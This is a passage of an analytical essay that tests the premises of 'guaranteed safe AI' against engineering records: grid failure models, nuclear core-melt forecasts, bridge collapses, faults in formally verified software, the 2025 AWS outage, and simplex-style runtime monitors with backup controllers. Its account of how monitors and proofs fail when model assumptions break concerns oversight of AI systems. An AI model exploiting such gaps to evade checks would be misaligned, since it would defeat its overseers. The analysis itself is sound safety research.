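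All of the eight regions except Florida and the West failed. Only Florida passed a second test, which simulated each generator's failures from its own hourly failure rate. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the severe cold of January 2014 had caused the largest violations, so the researchers removed both periods and ran the tests again. Five regions still failed the first test, and seven failed the second. Correlated failures occurred in every season.

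Small violations may not matter to a planner, so Murphy and colleagues also checked where correlated failures would have breached the 2.4-hour standard if planners had bought capacity assuming independence. Over the full four years, both methods identified the same four regions: the Northeast, the Southeast, Texas, and ReliabilityFirst, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and the Great Lakes. In ReliabilityFirst's worst hour, 22.6 percent of capacity was out, four times the region's average.

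The favorable results deserve less trust than the unfavorable ones. In September 2011, just before the study's four years of data begin, the western grid lost 7,000 megawatts of generation during the disturbance that blacked out San Diego, more than it lost in any event during the study.

Texas was on the list three years before the emergency of February 2021. The 70.5 hours of load shedding in that emergency equal what an average of 2.4 hours a year would allow over 29 years. The emergency alone can't prove that average wrong, because one such disaster every three decades would be consistent with it. But the 2012–2015 data had already given a separate reason to think the calculation was too optimistic.

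### Would a better model have caught it?

Modellers can include at least some of the causes of correlated failure. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (2019), by Murphy, Sowell and Apt, uses 23 years of data on 1,845 generators in PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States. It lets each generator's hourly chance of failing, and of recovering, depend on the temperature and on total demand. In the model, cold weather raises many generators' failure rates at once, so failures cluster without anyone specifying which plants fail together.

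The model was fitted to data up to 2015 and tested on data from 2016 to early 2018. The correlation between predicted and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for standard practice, which gives a plant the same outage probability in every hour of a year. These correlations measure how well a method predicts the timing of outages, which standard practice is barely designed to do. More important for planning, following standard practice would have meant buying too little reserve for about ten events since 2000 and too much most of the rest of the time.

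The new model still made large errors. It underpredicted outages most in January 2014, when gas plants ran short of fuel, and during Hurricane Sandy, which brought extreme wind and water but not extreme temperatures. The model included neither fuel supply nor storms. It was a worthwhile improvement, but the worst errors now occurred under other conditions that it left out, and a bound computed from it would have failed under those conditions.

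PJM's model understated the risk of shortage, but PJM got through these years partly because it had bought more capacity than its calculations could easily justify. That surplus probably covered much of the error. *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability* (Murphy, Lavin and Apt, 2020) found that ignoring temperature created a substantial risk of shortage in PJM, but also that PJM's capacity purchases made sense only if customers placed a very high value on avoiding blackouts. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, the reserve margin for 2018–19 was 26.6 percent. Buying capacity by month or season could have reduced it to 22.9 percent and saved $315 million a year, although the researchers had not yet accounted for long spells of extreme weather.

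Planning practice has since changed, at least in PJM. Graf's slides, *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, present a new method motivated by correlated outages, with results for the 2026/27 planning year. The method uses weather going back to the 1970s and sorts days by temperature. To simulate a cold day, it takes the plants' hourly performance from a real day that was about as cold. Plants that failed together on the real day therefore also fail together in the model, and nobody has to identify frozen valves or missing fuel as separate causes.

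This repair is sensible, but it depends on a few very cold days, and resampling the past can't show plants doing worse than they ever have. *Resource Accreditation Considering Correlated Outages*, an undated slide deck by Dison, describes most adequacy models as still drawing each plant's outages independently, and notes that adding the correlation produces larger combined outages.

### How often reactor cores melt

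Nuclear engineers face a harder forecasting problem, since they can't wait for enough accidents to measure the rate. Probabilistic risk assessment, also called probabilistic safety analysis, builds the rate up from parts. Analysts list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one they trace which safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. They estimate a frequency for the starting event and a probability for each failure, multiply along each path, and add up the paths:

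core damage frequency = Σᵢ fᵢ · pᵢ₁ · pᵢ₂ · …

Here fᵢ is how often starting event i happens per reactor per year, and each pᵢⱼ is the chance that the next safeguard fails, given everything that has gone wrong so far.

Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that each of its two backup diesel generators fails to start one time in 50, and that staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If the diesels fail independently, this sequence causes one core melt in 500,000 reactor-years (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1). If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years disables the outside supply and both diesels together, and staff have the same one-in-ten chance of failing to restore power, the flood causes one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, which is 50 times the rate. The tsunami at Fukushima was a similar event.

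Dalrymple and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how engineers can get stronger safety bounds. If two redundant components each have a failure rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, the combined rate is at most 1/n². They suggest applying this to sensors on a self-driving car, or to several models that check for malicious inputs. They state the independence condition explicitly, and experience with power plants suggests that it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the individual failure rates.

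The best-known early forecast is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Later German and American studies gave averages from one in 250,000 to one in 2,900, depending on the reactor.

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared these forecasts with experience. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years and, by the paper's count, had four core melts: at Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 3,700 reactor-years, more than five times the 1975 estimate. With so few events, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from one in 13,548 to one in 1,442 reactor-years, or about 1.5 to 14 times the 1975 estimate.

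At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts over those years was 0.74, and the chance of four or more was about 0.7 percent. The 1975 figure was therefore almost certainly too low as a forecast for the whole world. But the study was about American reactors, which had run for 3,731 reactor-years by then. The expected number for them was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was 17 percent, so Three Mile Island alone is weak evidence against the forecast. Rose and Sweeting left out the 1966 core melt in a demonstration reactor at Monroe, Michigan, as experimental. If we count it too, the forecast looks poor even for American reactors, because the chance of two or more was 1.5 percent.

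The worldwide result also depends on how accidents are defined. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the industry's World Nuclear Association, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents.

| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents (World Nuclear Association) | 2 | 18,500 | 1 in 9,250 |
| Core melts in power reactors, each site counted once (Rose and Sweeting) | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
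| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 6 | 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Forecast of core melts (Reactor Safety Study, 1975) | | | 1 in 20,000 |

The industry's count is the wrong one for testing this forecast, because the study predicted core melts, and a core can melt without a major release, as at Three Mile Island. The third row is arguably the right count, because the forecast is per reactor-year and three reactors melted at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting counted the site once because their confidence interval requires independent accidents and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. That is correct for the interval, but it understates the average rate.

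The 18,500 reactor-years include roughly 3,700 after 2011 in which, by the industry's count, no other major accident happened. Rose and Sweeting's rate implies about one core melt over that period, with a 36 percent chance of none. The lack of another major accident in those years is therefore consistent with both their estimate and a much lower one.

### Counting costs instead of meltdowns

Because core melts are rare, another approach is to study smaller accidents too. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) collected 216 events across the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mills to waste stores, and expressed the harm from each in dollars, with an allowance for deaths. They analysed the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, because records of smaller ones are less complete. They estimated separately how often such events happen and how their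 costs vary.

The frequency of events fell substantially, especially after Chernobyl, and has since stayed at about 0.003 per reactor per year. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an earlier version of the study with 174 events, found that the median cost of an event above the $20 million threshold also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. By the formula used earlier for blackouts, events in each tenfold range of costs then do about 2.8 times as much total damage as those in the range below. In the larger dataset, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 percent of all the damage.

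From this they estimate a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, if 388 reactors stay in operation. The 2015 version estimated 50 years, which suggests how much such estimates depend on the data and the model. The newer estimate works out to one event in 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. This doesn't directly contradict a forecast of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, because most core melts would presumably cost less than Fukushima. The paper's stronger criticism is that industry risk curves for nuclear accidents have thin tails, in which extreme losses contribute little, and the historical record is very different.

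Wheatley and colleagues report one of the answers that risk assessment specialists give, which is that most assessments have a limited scope. Many cover only normal operation, or only accidents that start inside the plant, so comparing their results with all accidents is unfair. This is a reasonable defence of the method. But people who used the results to decide whether a plant was safe needed them to cover earthquakes and floods too. For them, the specialists' answer amounts to saying that the model left out the conditions that mattered, which is the undermining reading.

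Another answer is that the industry learns from accidents. After Three Mile Island, plants got new emergency instructions and full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. After Fukushima, designers moved towards cooling that works for long periods without mains or diesel power. A rate that includes reactors from the 1960s may therefore overstate the risk from a reactor built today. Wheatley and colleagues concede that their data come mostly from older designs and that they did not account for improvements after Fukushima.

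Rose and Sweeting found mixed evidence that the nuclear industry has learned from experience. In a list of 99 accidents and incidents, the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. In a list of 16 more serious ones, it stayed at about 0.001 after the first few years. Both lists are incomplete because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its members' reports public for only 12 months. The recorded rate in the United States is also more than three times that of other countries, and the lists don't show whether it has more incidents or just discloses more of them.

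Learning from accidents may well have made reactors safer, but it also makes the forecasts harder to check. Plants are changed after each serious accident, and analysts then issue new, lower estimates for the improved versions. The most optimistic of the older estimates was one core melt per 250,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 443 reactors would have to run for more than 500 years before one core melt was expected, and nobody will run a fleet unchanged for that long.

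In *How safe is nuclear power* (2016), Rose and Sweeting take the high accident rate as support for Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The accident rate is some support, but it would look the same if a few failure rates had simply been underestimated, and Perrow's theory doesn't predict any particular accident rate.

A factor-of-five error is much smaller than the error in the grid example and respectable for a first attempt at forecasting something so rare, but it would still matter for a guarantee. If regulators had applied the one-in-10,000 limit from Dalrymple's sample specification to core melts per reactor-year, the 1975 forecast would have met it comfortably, but the record since then suggests that the reactors would probably have exceeded it.

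### Did theory stop bridges from falling?

Dalrymple and colleagues claim that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, citing the historian David McCullough's book on the Brooklyn Bridge. McCullough writes in a footnote, reproduced in Thingfinder's *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020), that some forty bridges a year fell in that decade, "or about one out of every four built".

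The 25 percent figure compares the number of bridges that fell in the 1870s with the number built in that decade. Many of those that fell were older, so the share of the decade's new bridges that fell within the decade must have been below 25 percent. The railway bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, for example, was eleven years old when it collapsed under a train in December 1876, killing about 80 people. The ratio also implies that Americans built only about 1,600 bridges in ten years, which seems low. However, collapses that killed nobody attracted little notice, so forty a year may be an undercount.

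The improvement is real even if the old figure is ten times too high, because the modern rate of under 0.4 percent per decade would still be less than a sixth of the corrected one. But we can't tell from these figures whether theory was responsible.

The engineer George Vose thought the theory was already good enough. In *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), he also reported at least forty collapses a year, and blamed nearly all the disasters on defects that competent inspectors would easily have found. Once an engineer knew the load, he wrote, calculating the size of each part took only the simplest arithmetic. But anyone could open a bridge works, and local officials bought the cheapest design. He described county commissioners in New England who consulted a well-known bridge engineer, heard that their design was unsafe, and built it anyway. No American law at the time required anyone to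 approve or inspect a bridge.

Vose was campaigning for public inspection, so he had a reason to make the engineering sound easy. Structure magazine recounts that the jury at the Ashtabula inquest found errors in both the bridge's design and its construction. McCullough gives another explanation, that derailed wheels tore at the floor and pulled on the truss in a way its builders had not allowed for. Better theory might have helped with either problem. But much of what Vose describes is better classed with the ignored warnings, because nobody had to act on an engineer's calculation. Laws, inspectors and better steel probably deserve a good part of the credit that Dalrymple and colleagues give to theory. This is partly good news for guaranteed safe AI, because its rule that no action may go ahead without a proof would work rather like a building law.

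Modern bridges fail for other reasons. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) examined more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000. That is again roughly forty a year, but the country now has about 600,000 bridges. Floods and scour caused almost 53 percent of the failures. Scour happens when moving water digs away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, so that a sound structure loses its support. Overloading and impacts from trucks, trains, ships and barges caused another 20 percent.

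Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* attributes 11.7 percent of the failures in what appears to be the same data to collisions. Ships or barges caused at least ten of these. Ship collisions cause a small share of failures but can destroy very large bridges, as one involving a container ship did in Baltimore in 2024.

Few of these causes are errors in the theory of structures. An engineer can calculate the forces in every beam correctly, and the bridge can still fail because the river moves its bed or a ship loses power and hits it. Theory and regulation together made the failures they covered rare, and most of the remaining failures now come from conditions outside the structural calculation. The very low overall rate fits the supporting reading, while the causes of the remaining failures largely fit the undermining reading.

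Engineers now assess scour, and their ratings are the closest thing in this record to forecasts for individual bridges. Engineers Ireland cites a study by Cook and Barr, which found that 57 percent of the New York State bridges that failed from scour had been rated stable. How well the ratings predicted failure depends on what share of all bridges were rated stable. If 90 percent were, the other 10 percent suffered 43 percent of the failures, and a bridge with a poor rating was about seven times as likely to fail as one rated stable. Ratings like that would help engineers decide which bridges to repair first, but they would not justify a guarantee that any particular bridge won't be washed away.

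## What has gone wrong in systems that were formally proved correct?

Formally verified software is a more direct test of proofs than scour ratings, core-melt frequencies or grid models. Those are forecasts, so a defender of guaranteed safe AI can say that their errors don't count against proofs. Verified software comes with a computer-checked proof that the program behaves as its specification requires. The proof still relies on the specification, the tools that check the proof, the hardware, and any unverified code that the program uses. Engineers call these the trusted computing base. Researchers and professional attackers have searched several verified systems for faults and usually reported where each fault lay.

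### A compiler with a proof

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can make a correct program incorrect without warning. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the source code. In 2011 the proof did not cover the front end, the part that first reads and interprets the source.

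Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 faults. Every compiler, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

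Six of CompCert's wrong-code faults were in the unverified front end. One affected a check that −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The comparison is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false.

Two more faults came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a number, which limits it to values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The developers had assumed that the assembler, a separate program that handles the last step of translation, would reject such numbers. It did, so the omission was fairly harmless.

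The researchers found no faults in CompCert's optimising stages, but they found some in those stages of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that had produced no wrong code in tests with Csmith, after about six years of processor time. Counting each processor core separately, that is more than twice the computing time they used to compare 21 versions of the compilers GCC and LLVM.

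Testing also improved the ordinary compilers. LLVM 2.6 miscompiled about 2,500 of every million random programs, while LLVM 2.8 miscompiled only 2, after developers had fixed many of the reported faults. Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so a low error rate on its programs is weak evidence about those features. A proof about an optimising stage, by contrast, covers every program the stage can receive. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end faults by extending the proof to cover the kind of number conversion that had caused them.

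### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, and many such systems keep copies of the same data on each computer so that they can survive a crash. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent even if messages arrive late or not at all. Programmers often make mistakes when they turn these rules into code.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and ran the systems while simulating duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and other disturbances, and they found 16 faults.

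| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools reported any program as verified if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
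| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The team spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol faults.

Most of the 11 connection faults came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. In one test, a duplicated message let a user see the reply to a request but not the request itself, which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out.

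One fault is harder to classify. A function that Verdi's tools generated from verified source code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. The proof did not cover the function's memory use. The crash could spread from server to server until the whole system was down. Fonseca and colleagues count it among the connection faults, which is reasonable because no proved statement was false, though the distinction would matter little to a user whose servers had all crashed.

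The researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about the specification fault. The researchers changed seven lines of the program to disable its protection against repeated requests, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this protection. Both sides agreed on what the proof covered, but users might have expected it to cover more.

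IronFleet's most alarming fault was in its tools. The developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, so it crashed on startup. The script meant to read the verification results did not detect the crash, and would build a program even if the program contained a plainly false claim. The small proof checker that Dalrymple proposes would reduce the risk of errors in the checker's reasoning, but Fonseca and colleagues found no such errors. The critical tool faults they found were in the surrounding scripts and error handling.

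For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of fault reports from four unverified systems in wide use. Of the 555 faults, 12 were in protocols, with at least one of these in each system. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, finding no protocol faults in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

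Such a proof may cover little of a system. Protocol faults made up only about 2 percent of the 555, while storage and management tools accounted for 70 percent. Protocol faults may be more serious than average, but proving the most difficult part of a system correct can leave most of its other faults in place.

A proof about a design also gives less assurance than a proof about code. Two of the four unverified systems, LogCabin and etcd, use the Raft protocol, which has a published proof on paper, yet they had three protocol faults between them that year. Verdi implements Raft with a proof of the code itself, and the researchers found no protocol faults in it. Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has an interest in the question, has also written about faults in Raft implementations. It credits the formal specification with preventing many more, but notes that specifications are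 rarely complete and that the code depends on its programmers' assumptions.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hired professional attackers to test verified software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from people who ran the programme or built its software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the tests in the most detail.

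A central component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the main proof shows that the kernel does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no program can change or read another's data without permission. For one family of processors, the proofs extend to the final machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

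The attackers had the source code and design documents throughout, and usually six weeks for each test.

| Stage | Additional access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | None | Serious weaknesses in every vehicle; the attackers took control of the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | None | The attackers could not break into the rebuilt quadcopter |
| Phase 2 | Full control of the section of the computer running the camera software | They destroyed the camera software but could not leave that section or disturb the flight |
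| Helicopter flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software, and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance | Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew safely |

DARPA (2025) says its team trusted the software enough to repeat the attack with two test pilots aboard the Little Bird. In August 2021 the agency invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they failed.

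Other changes besides the proofs also helped protect the vehicles. Engineers had rewritten software in a language that prevents common memory errors, made the vehicles reject unauthenticated commands, and divided the software into separate parts. The quadcopter withstood the first round of attacks before it ran the seL4 microkernel. The second phase gives the best evidence for seL4, because the attackers started inside the system and only the isolation it enforced separated them from the flight controls.

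The test rules barred attacks on some of the proofs' assumptions. The programme assumed correct hardware and excluded physical tampering and radio jamming. The seL4 proofs also leave out timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. The proof for the software that sets up the system at start-up covered a precise model of the code but not the code itself. No one had formally proved that the pieces together made the whole vehicle secure.

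More recent work suggests the limits still matter. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens drones relying only on the HACMS approach or only on runtime monitoring. But companies are still adopting the kernel. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2025) describe its initial integration into the company's software for managing autonomous aircraft missions.

### Verifying a network's configuration

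Communication networks have verifiers of their own. These programs read the configuration files of a network's routers and compute where the network would send any packet of data. A typical verifier works in four steps:

1. It simulates the routing protocol. Each router tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours filter these offers as their configurations require, choose the best by a fixed order of preference, and pass their choices on. The simulation continues until no router changes its choice.
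2. It records the result as a forwarding table for each router, which lists the next stop for each range of addresses.
3. It groups together all packets that the network treats alike.
4. It follows each group from router to router and checks a requirement, for instance that nothing from the guest network reaches the payroll server.

The grouping makes complete coverage possible. Suppose a router sends addresses beginning with 10.1 to one neighbour and all others beginning with 10 to a second neighbour, and drops everything else. The 4.3 billion addresses of the older internet standard then fall into three groups, so three checks cover them all. This is much closer to the guarantee Dalrymple wants than a grid's contingency analysis is.

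However, the first step requires an accurate model of the routers, and manufacturers interpret or extend the routing standards in different ways. Engineers at Alibaba had to keep correcting the models in Hoyan, a verifier for the company's global network that they described in 2020, to account for vendor-specific behaviour. In 2021 Birkner and others generated configurations, compared several verifiers' results with the behaviour of real router software, and found errors in the verifiers.

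These faults resemble those in the western grid's model in 1996, but network operators can correct their models more easily. They can compare a router's actual forwarding table with the model's prediction during normal operation, whereas the grid engineers learned most about their model from a blackout.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected most services in Northern Virginia, its most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025). AWS engineers have used formal methods for years, but nobody had verified the component that failed, so the outage was not a failure of verification. Craig Howard, an engineer on the team responsible, said in a conference talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that his team had formal models of many other parts of the service but not of this one.

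The service was DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A customer's computer finds DynamoDB's address by looking it up in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS program, the planner, regularly writes a plan for DynamoDB's entries in the directory. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply these plans. The copies run at separate sites so that losing one does no harm.

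AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and Howard's talk together give this sequence:

1. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and it was. The enactor then failed several times in a row to obtain a lock, which lets only one enactor at a time make changes, and fell far behind.
2. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second enactor put one of them into effect.
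3. The first enactor finally obtained the lock and applied its old plan over the newer one. It did not repeat the check.
4. The second enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come back into use, leaving DynamoDB's main directory entry for the region empty.
5. The enactors also kept a record of the last active plan so that engineers could return to it quickly. Their code could not handle an active plan that no longer existed, so no enactor could install a new one.

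Engineers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. AWS engineers had to repair the directory by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure. By then the failure had disrupted other services. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much delayed work that it could no longer catch up, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from that state.

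The event lasted about 14.5 hours. A customer who lost service for all of it, and at no other time that year, would have had 99.83 percent availability, slightly lower than the average for American electricity customers in 2024.

Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog about software failures, points out that the redundant enactors, the lock, the clean-up and the record for returning to an old plan were all meant to improve reliability. This fits Perrow's argument that safety devices add new interactions, although one outage can't establish his general theory.

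After the outage, Howard's team built a formal model in TLA+, a language for describing every state a system can reach and checking requirements in each one. Using the model, they found that the original design was correct. Programmers had later introduced the fault through small changes that departed from it. Howard concluded that a formal model built at the start would not necessarily have helped.

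Amazon's AI assistant, Q, helped to build the model, which is one sign that such modelling now takes less work. The engineers then had Q compare the model with the code that had been running on the day. It found the differences that had led to the race condition, along with others that were deliberate simplifications in the model. This is a promising use of AI, because comparing a model with changing code is tedious and people rarely keep it up. But the engineers already knew there was a race condition, so the case doesn't show how often such a search would find a fault that nobody suspected, or how many false alarms it would raise.

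*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), a reconstruction by an outside engineer, shows how much depends on a model's level of detail. The first version of the model treated an enactor's work as a single uninterrupted step, so the fault could not occur in it. When the engineer split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checking tool found a sequence that deleted the active plan. Both versions had the same requirement, never to delete the plan in use. A proof based on the first version would have been mathematically correct but would have missed the fault.

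The case therefore partly supports each reading. Formal checking could have found the fault if it had used a sufficiently detailed model of the software as it ran in October 2025. A proof of the original design, or of a coarser model, would have given false confidence.

It also exposes a difficulty for any system that checks actions before allowing them, as guaranteed safe AI would. The first enactor checked its plan before acting, and the result was correct at the time but no longer correct when the enactor applied the plan. A proof about an action has to cover any delay between the check and the action, including whatever other programs may do in the meantime.

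### How well the proofs held

The proved statements held in all of these studies. Leaving aside CompCert's crashes, the two software studies found 24 faults: 17 in the code around the proved part (counting Verdi's memory fault), 3 in verification tools, 2 in specifications and 2 in a processor model. The HACMS attackers didn't defeat the isolation that seL4 was proved to provide.

Assumptions at the boundary often failed, and CompCert, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each had at least one such fault. Nobody has counted the assumptions that held, so these studies can't give a failure rate per assumption. The three distributed systems were also research prototypes, and a commercial product would probably have had more testing. But a developer who proves a new system correct should still expect some of the proof's untested assumptions to be false.

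This supports the undermining reading's second premise, that a proof relative to a model cannot cover conditions outside the model. It also supports the defender's point that proofs provide something forecasts don't. The software proofs were right about everything they covered, while the planners' calculations of supply shortages were wrong even about the outages they were meant to predict.

Proofs also help engineers decide where to test. In the three distributed systems, the connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totalled a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 faults. They designed the tests after finding those faults, so the tests would probably detect a smaller share of new ones. A developer can test a few hundred lines thoroughly, or extend the proof to cover them, as CompCert's developer did.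 Spain's grid operator had no similarly small set of parts to test before the 2025 blackout.

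## Would more conservative models and automatic fallbacks have prevented the failures?

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept that engineers can't test every assumption behind a model of a whole power grid. They mainly argue that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it errs on the safe side. They add that if the model understates the danger, a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether observations still fit the model, can hand control to a simpler, trusted backup controller. The Texas emergency of February 2021 is a good test of the claim about models, as is a British power cut in August 2019 for the claim about backups.

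### Bounds instead of forecasts

A conservative model allows for at least every behaviour the real system can show. It can be as simple as a pair of intervals. Suppose a town's demand tomorrow will be between 900 and 1,000 megawatts, and its power plants will be able to supply between 1,050 and 1,200. The smallest possible surplus is 1,050 − 1,000 = 50 megawatts, so the town will have enough power, even though nobody has forecast the exact demand or supply. If a plant breaks down and supply falls to 980 megawatts, the supply interval was wrong and the conclusion may be wrong too. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs accuracy more than exactness. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

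These intervals contain no probabilities. Computer scientists call this kind of model nondeterministic. It lists what may happen without stating how likely each possibility is, and the verifier has to check them all. A probabilistic model of ten power plants needs a failure rate for each plant and an assumption about whether they fail together, which is where the planners' calculations went wrong. A nondeterministic model can allow any three of the ten to be out at once, for any reason. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every behaviour. The modellers would not need to predict what people will do, but they would still have to justify the set, just as a planner would have to justify the number three.

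A model can also combine the two approaches, for instance by putting each plant's failure probability between 5 and 25 percent. If ten such plants fail independently, the chance that at least three are out is between about 1 and 47 percent. The upper bound is easy to defend but of little use to a planner. One of Ammann's examples has a similar drawback. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a program would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

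Operations researchers call this cost the price of robustness, after a 2004 paper of that name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Their approach guards against a limited number of quantities taking their worst values at once, instead of all of them. Suppose that 100 plants can each deliver between 60 and 100 megawatts in cold weather. A planner who assumes the worst for every plant can count on 6,000 megawatts. A planner who assumes the worst for only 30 plants, and the midpoint of 80 megawatts for the others, can count on 7,400. If the plants vary independently and symmetrically around the midpoint, the chance of getting less than that is at most

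e^(−Γ²/2n) = e^(−30²/200) ≈ 1.1 percent

where n is the number of plants and Γ is the number assumed to be at their worst. Accepting a risk of about 1 percent therefore gives the planner 23 percent more usable capacity. But this bargain depends on independence. If one cold spell pushes all 100 plants to their minimum, the planner is 1,400 megawatts short.

### Handing over to a backup

Some useful models have no proven bound on their error. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the paddle's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the simulation approximated it with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has certified how far the springs depart from real rubber. A monitor could compare real data with the simulation's predictions and switch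 to a backup controller if they diverged.

The simplex architecture is a stricter version of this arrangement. A capable main controller, which may be too complicated to verify, runs the system while a simple verified backup stands by. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the system safe from there under any conditions the model allows. Before each step, the monitor computes every state that the main controller's next action could lead to. The action goes ahead only if all of those states are recoverable; otherwise, the backup takes over while it still can. Because the system starts in a recoverable state and every permitted step keeps it in one, the backup can always keep it safe, provided that the model is right.

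In black-box simplex, the version Ammann describes, the monitor has to look only a couple of steps ahead. This is a good answer to critics who say that proofs will be feasible only over short periods.

For example, a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second might have a backup controller that can only brake. If the brakes slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, to stop. With a check every half second, the car covers another 10 metres between checks. The main controller can therefore be left to control the car at that speed or slower while the road ahead is clear for more than 43 metres, even if nobody understands how it makes its decisions.

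On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and stopping would take 100 metres. The monitor would still hand over at 43 metres, as designed, and the car would crash. Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this by giving the backup systems in their driving example separate world models with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. They also point out that switching off is not always safe, since a moving car needs somebody or something to steer it.

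The defence therefore succeeds if the bound includes what actually happens. Otherwise, it succeeds only if the monitor detects the problem in time and the backup can still reach a safe state.

### The extreme winter scenario in Texas

Before the winter of 2020–21, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, calculated whether it would have enough power in several scenarios. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that ERCOT expected to have 82,513 megawatts of capacity available at the winter peak, before subtracting outages.

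| | ERCOT's most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate of demand without load shedding or other reductions) |
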